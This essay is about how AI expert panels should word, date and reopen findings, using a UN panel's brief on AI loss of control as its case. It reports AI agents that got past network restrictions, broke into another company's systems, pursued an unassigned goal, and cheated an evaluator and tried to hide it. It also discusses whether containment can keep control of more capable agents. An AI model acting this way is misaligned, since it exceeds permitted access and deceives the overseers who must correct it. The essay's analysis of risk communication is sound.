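*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the first thematic brief from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, shows how experts can write about a frightening event without overclaiming. It concerns an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing got past network restrictions and broke into another company's systems, without anyone directing the individual steps.

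The members separated what the incident showed from what might follow if more capable agents behaved in similar ways. They defined loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. They gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control, but they didn't treat this uncertainty as a sign of safety. They pointed out that stopping these agents did not show that people would keep control of more capable ones.

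Other panels should also state what does not follow from their uncertainty, which can prevent two mistakes. If experts write only that they cannot estimate a probability, some readers will assume it is close to zero, and others will assume the experts are hiding something alarming.

They were less careful about separating the record from their interpretation of it. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes them as writing that the agents "collectively pursued a goal that developers had not assigned". Logs can show what the agents did, but the claim that they were pursuing a goal is an inference from their actions. That inference may well be the best explanation, but it should still have its own confidence rating.

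The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, presents neglect of basic cybersecurity as the "default interpretation" and the possibility that training leads agents to adopt their own goals as the graver concern. It doesn't mention how many of the 40 members favoured each interpretation.

The release also contains the line "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", which Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, used in its headline without mentioning the members' refusal to predict a severe loss of control. A panel can't choose what journalists quote, but it can hold its press release to the same standards as its report and put the qualification in the sentence they are most likely to quote.

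### Expiry dates and reopening

Even a well-written finding can go out of date, and people who read it later may not know. The US National Institutes of Health eventually put a notice on its consensus statements more than five years old, warning that some of the material was likely to be out of date and "at worst simply wrong". In 2007, Kaveh Shojania and colleagues checked 100 systematic reviews of medical research and found that 23% needed updating within two years; findings about AI will probably need updating sooner.

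The International AI Safety Report publishes interim updates as well as a yearly report. *International AI Safety Report, First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) explains that important changes can happen within months or even weeks, too fast for a yearly report. For example, the length of the software tasks that leading systems could complete half the time had risen from 18 minutes to over two hours in a year. A month later, *International AI Safety Report, Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covered changes in safeguards since January and the remaining uncertainties. It reported that the number of companies with published safety frameworks had more than doubled during the year, to at least 12.

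The updates can also become badly out of date within a year. In October 2025 Bengio and colleagues cautioned that evidence of models misleading their evaluators came mainly from laboratory settings. In September 2026 Bengio said in the UN panel's press release that the agents' misconduct, which included cheating an evaluator and trying to hide it, had happened "in a real system, not a laboratory".

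Rushed updates can also introduce small errors that matter. The first update has a disclaimer that it "does not represent" the views of the chair or any other contributor. Taken literally, this means that none of them agreed with it. The second update has the more sensible wording "does not necessarily represent".

A panel can print an expiry date next to each finding to help readers who have only the original report and won't see an update. Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that new evidence will overturn a finding. The chance that it still stands is 0.95⁵, or 77%, after five months, and 0.95¹², or 54%, after a year. To keep that chance at 75% or more, the panel would have to review the finding within five months. The monthly rate is a guess, but making it would force the members to consider which findings are most likely to be overturned.

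The members also have to decide what happens if they miss a review. They could let a reassuring finding lapse but leave a warning in place, marked as overdue for review. If warnings lapsed too, a company could get rid of one by delaying the panel's work past the review date.

Important evidence may appear between scheduled reviews, so each finding should also come with a list of results that would reopen it. If members write the list before they know which side the next piece of evidence will favour, they will find it harder to change their standards later. Critics will also know what evidence they need to produce to reopen a finding.

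Anyone can petition the National Toxicology Program to add a substance to its cancer list or remove one. If the program's scientists reject a petition, the petitioner can submit it again with further justification. An AI panel could handle requests to reopen its findings the same way and publish its reasons for each rejection. It could also let any three members force a review, in case the majority is too attached to its own finding.

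### Model wording for three claims

The drafts below are for an imaginary panel of ten and cover the three sample claims about violations, control and probability. The votes, dates and failure rate are examples.

> **Violations.** All ten of us accept that AI agents have violated safety instructions in documented cases (robust evidence, high agreement). People outside the company involved have checked the records of at least one case. We make no claim about why the agents did this or how often it happens. This finding has no expiry date, but we will reopen it if those records prove false or show that the agents never received the instructions.

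This draft concerns past events, so a new model can't make it false. The UN panel's July report was less clear on this point. Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, quotes this sentence from the report: "There are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions." That would be true even if no agent had ever violated an instruction. A panel should report the violations and the lack of a guarantee separately.

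> **Control.** We know of no published method that would keep serious failures below one in 10,000 tasks for AI agents more capable than today's, though developers may have better unpublished methods. A serious failure is one in which people cannot direct, constrain or stop an agent before it does lasting damage. Eight of us accept this finding and two do not (medium evidence, medium agreement). The two think several layers of containment could meet the standard, and their statement and our reply follow. They agree that we considered their case fairly and that this text can stand as the panel's view. This finding expires in five months. We will reopen it sooner if independent researchers show a method meets the standard in tests that the agents cannot distinguish from real use.

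The panel should choose a failure rate that somebody could test. Researchers would need to run about 30,000 tasks without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000. For a rate of one in a million, they would need about three million tasks, and almost no one could afford to run that many to reopen the finding.

The sentence about the dissenters uses Beatty and Moore's idea. If the two members did not think they had received a fair hearing, the panel would have to remove that sentence and print their complaint.

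> **Probability.** Eight of us put the probability that AI will kill more than a million people by 2040 at about 1%, and two put it at about 30% (limited evidence, low agreement). The eight expect people to notice a dangerous system in time to stop it, and the two do not. We give no combined figure because these are personal judgments and nobody has a record of accurately forecasting such events. Our disagreement is not evidence that the risk is small or large. We will publish new estimates in six months, or sooner if an incident or experiment changes our view of whether people would notice in time.

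A journalist who quotes only the opening sentence of this draft will accurately report that the experts disagree. If the draft opened with the mean, the headline would probably be that experts see a 6.8% chance of disaster, even though none of the ten believes that figure.

None of the drafts recommends how much a government should spend on preventing a catastrophe. A National Institutes of Health conference in 1977 and a Danish one in 1983 reached different conclusions about breast cancer screening. *Explicating different ways of consensus making* quotes Miriam Solomon's suggestion that such recommendations can differ because countries have different resources or values. An AI panel that reports to many governments can give them all the same findings and let each decide how to respond.
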